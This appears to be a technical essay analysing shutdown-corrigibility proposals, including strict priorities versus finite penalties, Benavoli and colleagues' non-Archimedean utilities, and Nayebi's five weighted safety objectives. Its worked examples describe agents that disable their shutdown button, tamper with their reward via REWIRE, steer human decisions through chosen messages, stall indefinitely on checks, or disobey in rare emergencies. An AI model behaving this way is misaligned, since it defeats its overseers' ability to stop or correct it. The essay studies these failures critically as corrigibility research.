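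In this example, a penalty of 4 and a strict priority lead to the same choice, but they rank other policies differently. Compare an agent that always chooses PRESS, and does no work, with one that chooses LEAVE but disables the button one time in a thousand. The strict priority ranks the idle agent higher, while a penalty of 1,000 ranks the other higher, because it subtracts only 1 on average and the work is worth about 5.5. A larger penalty moves the point where the ranking changes but never removes it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no single reward function reproduces a strict priority between two rewards, unless one of them is trivial or they rank policies in the same or exactly opposite ways.

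A large enough penalty for disobedience can still produce the same best policy as the ranking in any one finite MDP. The penalty must exceed the largest possible task gain divided by the smallest possible shortfall in obedience, so it may have to be very large if the agent can disobey with a very small probability.

Strict priorities add little difficulty to working with an MDP. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that an agent with strict priorities still has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. Constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises one total while keeping another within a limit set by the designer, do not always have such a policy.

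### Can a finite bonus be enough?

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a robot that must never disobey has to give obedience strict priority over its task. In their model, the robot chooses how to do the task and whether a shutdown takes place. It must never block a shutdown that the human has requested or cause one that she hasn't. Its preferences about shutdown must also be independent of its preferences about the task, which implies that its utility is the sum of the values of the shutdown choice and the task.

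Their Proposition 6 shows that the value of the shutdown choice must depend on what the human asked for. A fixed value would have to favour shutdown when she requests it and running when she doesn't, which is impossible. The designer can instead give the robot a bonus for doing what the human asked.

The bonus for obeying has to exceed the largest possible difference in task value. If each task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus above 10 is enough for one task, but three tasks need a bonus above 30 and a hundred need one above 1,000. An infinite bonus would cover any number of tasks, but it would leave the robot no reason to prefer a task worth 7 to one worth 3, because infinity plus either number is still infinity. Benavoli and colleagues therefore keep obedience and task value as separate numbers and compare obedience first. A robot that obeys and does a task worth 7 ranks as (1, 7), which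 is better than (1, 3), and both are better than (0, 1,000). Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of the lower good adds up to the higher one.

The argument depends on task values that add up without limit. If the robot does one task per step and discounts with γ = 0.9, all its future tasks are worth at most 100, so a single finite bonus can outweigh them. The case for a strict priority is stronger for an agent that doesn't discount and may receive any number of tasks. The model also contains only one decision, so it leaves out an agent that gives something up now to influence its button later.

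Benavoli and colleagues warn that a program may not learn this priority from examples of human choices. If the data do not record whether the human wanted a shutdown, the program learns whichever choice was more common, and the robot then always tries to block a shutdown or always tries to cause one. They recommend building in the priority for shutdown and learning only the task values, but leave the implementation to future work.

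### Nayebi's proposition about single rewards

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* begins with a negative result about agents that maximise one discounted reward. Proposition 1 concerns POMDPs with three features:

- an action OFF leads to an absorbing off state with a reward of 0;
- an action REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward;
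- some states that people regard as catastrophic carry a positive reward.

The agent refuses to shut down whenever continuing has positive expected value under its belief. It also prefers REWIRE to honest work. In the running example, a constant reward of 3 per step would be worth 30 from the time it began, while working is worth 10. If the agent can reach a valuable resource only through a catastrophic state, it goes through that state. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can satisfy all five requirements of Soares and colleagues across this class of POMDPs.

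Much of this conclusion follows from the assumptions that catastrophe is rewarding and that tampering is more rewarding than anything else. Nayebi's own agent also maximises a single number, a weighted sum of five objectives. It avoids the result because those objectives reward different things, and because the one-round theorem about it does not include REWIRE among the available actions.

### Five objectives in order

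The theorem uses the partially observable off-switch game, with the addition that the assistant can send the human a message. The objectives, from highest to lowest priority, are:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Access to the switch: 0 if the assistant leaves the probability that the switch works unchanged, and down to −1 if it changes it.
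3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: between −1 and 0, depending on how much the assistant changes a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works.
5. The task: between −B and B.

Nayebi gives these objectives decreasing positive weights α₁ to α₅ and requires three gaps between them:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

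α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the size of the smallest impact that is not zero. If B = 10 and c = 0.5, the weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 meet all three conditions.

The proof changes one thing at a time. If an assistant that sometimes acts without waiting waits instead, the deference term rises by 2 × 73 = 146. In the worst case, it loses 84 on truthfulness, 41 on impact and 20 on the task, a total of 145, so waiting is always better. By the same reasoning, replacing a lie with the truth gains at least 84 − 41 − 20 = 23, and avoiding an impact gains at least 20.5 − 20 = 0.5. Once the higher objectives are settled, the assistant does as well as it can on the task.

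Under Theorem 1, the assistant waits regardless of what each side knows or how poor the human's judgement is. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, always waiting is the best policy if the assistant reports the type of code, but not if it cannot communicate.

The proof assumes that the assistant always has a truthful message that leads to zero impact. Many useful tasks change something that the fourth objective measures. With the weights above, an impact of 0.5 lowers the weighted total by 20.5, which is more than any task can add, so the assistant would choose its messages to make the human refuse.

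Waiting does not guarantee a good result either. Nayebi gives an example in which the human approves everything, and each approved action is worth −2 while shutting down would have been worth −1. To guarantee that the human does not lose on average, Nayebi adds the vigilance and caution conditions from *Human Control*.

### When the objectives are only approximately right

Theorem 2 allows for errors. Let ε_model be the largest error in the assistant's estimate of the weighted sum, and ε_ctrl the amount by which its policy falls short of the best one. The probability that it fails to wait, lies or has an impact is at most

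(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the Δs are the safety margins, here 1, 23 and 0.5. The second factor is about 3.04, so a combined error of 0.1 allows a failure probability of up to 30%, although 0.1 is less than a thousandth of the highest possible score of 125. Multiplying all the weights by ten would widen the margins, but it would also magnify any errors in the five objectives.

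Theorem 3 extends the bound to T rounds with discounting. The chance of any failure is now at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

Here C is the sum of 1/(Δ − ε₀) over the three margins, and each margin must be larger than

ε₀ = 2γ(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)/(1 − γ)

This is the largest loss in later rounds that a change in one round could cause. With the weights above and γ = 0.9, ε₀ is 3,762, while the margins are 1, 23 and 0.5. Larger weights don't help, because they raise ε₀ too. Weights alone can be enough only if the discount factor is below 0.1, although Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3. The impact margin is smaller than α₄, and the weights in ε₀ add up to more than 4.5α₄, so the condition requires 9γ/(1 − γ) < 1. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but doesn't prove that a cap would preserve the priorities.

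The running example shows what can go wrong with a patient agent. Suppose it earns 1 on the deference objective in each round in which it defers, −1 when it disables the button, and 0 once it is off. Its discounted totals for deference alone are:

- LEAVE: 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5
- PREVENT: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

The agent disables its shutdown button so that it can keep deferring. Ranking obedience strictly above the task strengthens this incentive, because nothing ranked lower can outweigh it. A designer could avoid the problem by giving 0 for deferring and −1 for disobeying, so that an agent that has been shut down scores as well as one that keeps obeying.

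Even when γ is small enough, the bound grows quickly with the number of rounds. The agent gives little weight to late rounds, so even a high chance of late misbehaviour can cause only a small error in its total. With γ = 0.05, the last factor in the bound is about 5 × 10¹¹ for ten rounds.

Theorem 3 has two further parts, and both are weak. One concerns gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1. Over 100 rounds, its bound allows up to a 99.6% chance that the loss exceeds 0.9, even if the agent never fails in the ways listed above. The other guarantees a benefit to the human only if the task is worth at least B, the maximum, in every round. The task would therefore have to go perfectly every time, and the formula then allows no error.

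The theorem also assumes that any agent the assistant creates inherits the five objectives. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever misbehave. To check for misbehaviour within a limited number of steps, Nayebi proposes simulating the agent repeatedly. But the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 25%, so it would probably pass one that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs.

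### Giving up everything for a tiny probability

Suppose an agent gives the probability that it will shut down when asked strict priority over its task. Its off switch fails 0.1% of the time. The agent can use a step to check the wiring, which halves the chance of failure but does nothing for the task, and it can repeat this without limit. The first check raises the probability of obeying from 99.9% to 99.95%, and the twentieth would still raise it by about one part in a billion. The agent prefers each of these gains to any amount of work, so it keeps checking and never starts the task.

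An agent with a finite penalty for failure stops checking once another check would lose more than it gains. Suppose the agent subtracts 10,000 times the chance of failure from its reward, and the first four checks reduce this penalty by 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63. Each check also delays work that is worth 10 when it begins, which lowers the work's discounted value by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. The agent makes three checks and then starts work. If the penalty were 1,000 times the chance of failure, it would make none.

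Benavoli and colleagues recognise the difficulty in other rules. A robot with a strict rule against killing could not drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown largely escapes the problem because the instruction is clear, its consequences can be modelled, and people can prepare for them, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. But an agent may still fail to carry out a clear instruction. Their formal model avoids the problem only because the robot's choice determines whether it shuts down, so the probability of obeying is always 0 or 1.

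Nayebi's agent would not check its switch endlessly. Its first objective depends only on whether it waits, and its second penalises any change in the switch's reliability, including an improvement. The agent therefore also has a reason not to repair a broken switch. The second objective is not a strict priority either, because none of the three weight gaps involves α₂. With a weight of 43, a 1% drop in reliability lowers the agent's score by 0.43, which a modest gain on the task could outweigh. Theorem 1 excludes this by assuming that an assistant that waits never affects the switch.

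The fourth objective does have the problem with tiny amounts. If the smallest possible impact is 0.01 instead of 0.5, α₄ must rise above 2,000, and the agent will give up any task to avoid that impact. The 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers two adjustments. One rounds small impacts up to a fixed minimum, which keeps the weights from growing too large but makes the agent treat negligible impacts as larger than they are. The other ignores impacts below a threshold, so the agent can accept them for its task. Neither applies to the objectives for deference and the switch.

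A more general remedy is to relax the priority. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes methods that only require the policy to come within some ε of the best possible result on the higher objective before the lower one counts. With ε = 0.01%, the agent in the example makes four checks and then works. But the agent may also give up that much reliability for even a tiny gain in work. If the designer measures obedience as an average over all situations, and emergencies make up one situation in ten thousand, the agent could disobey in every emergency and still stay within the limit.
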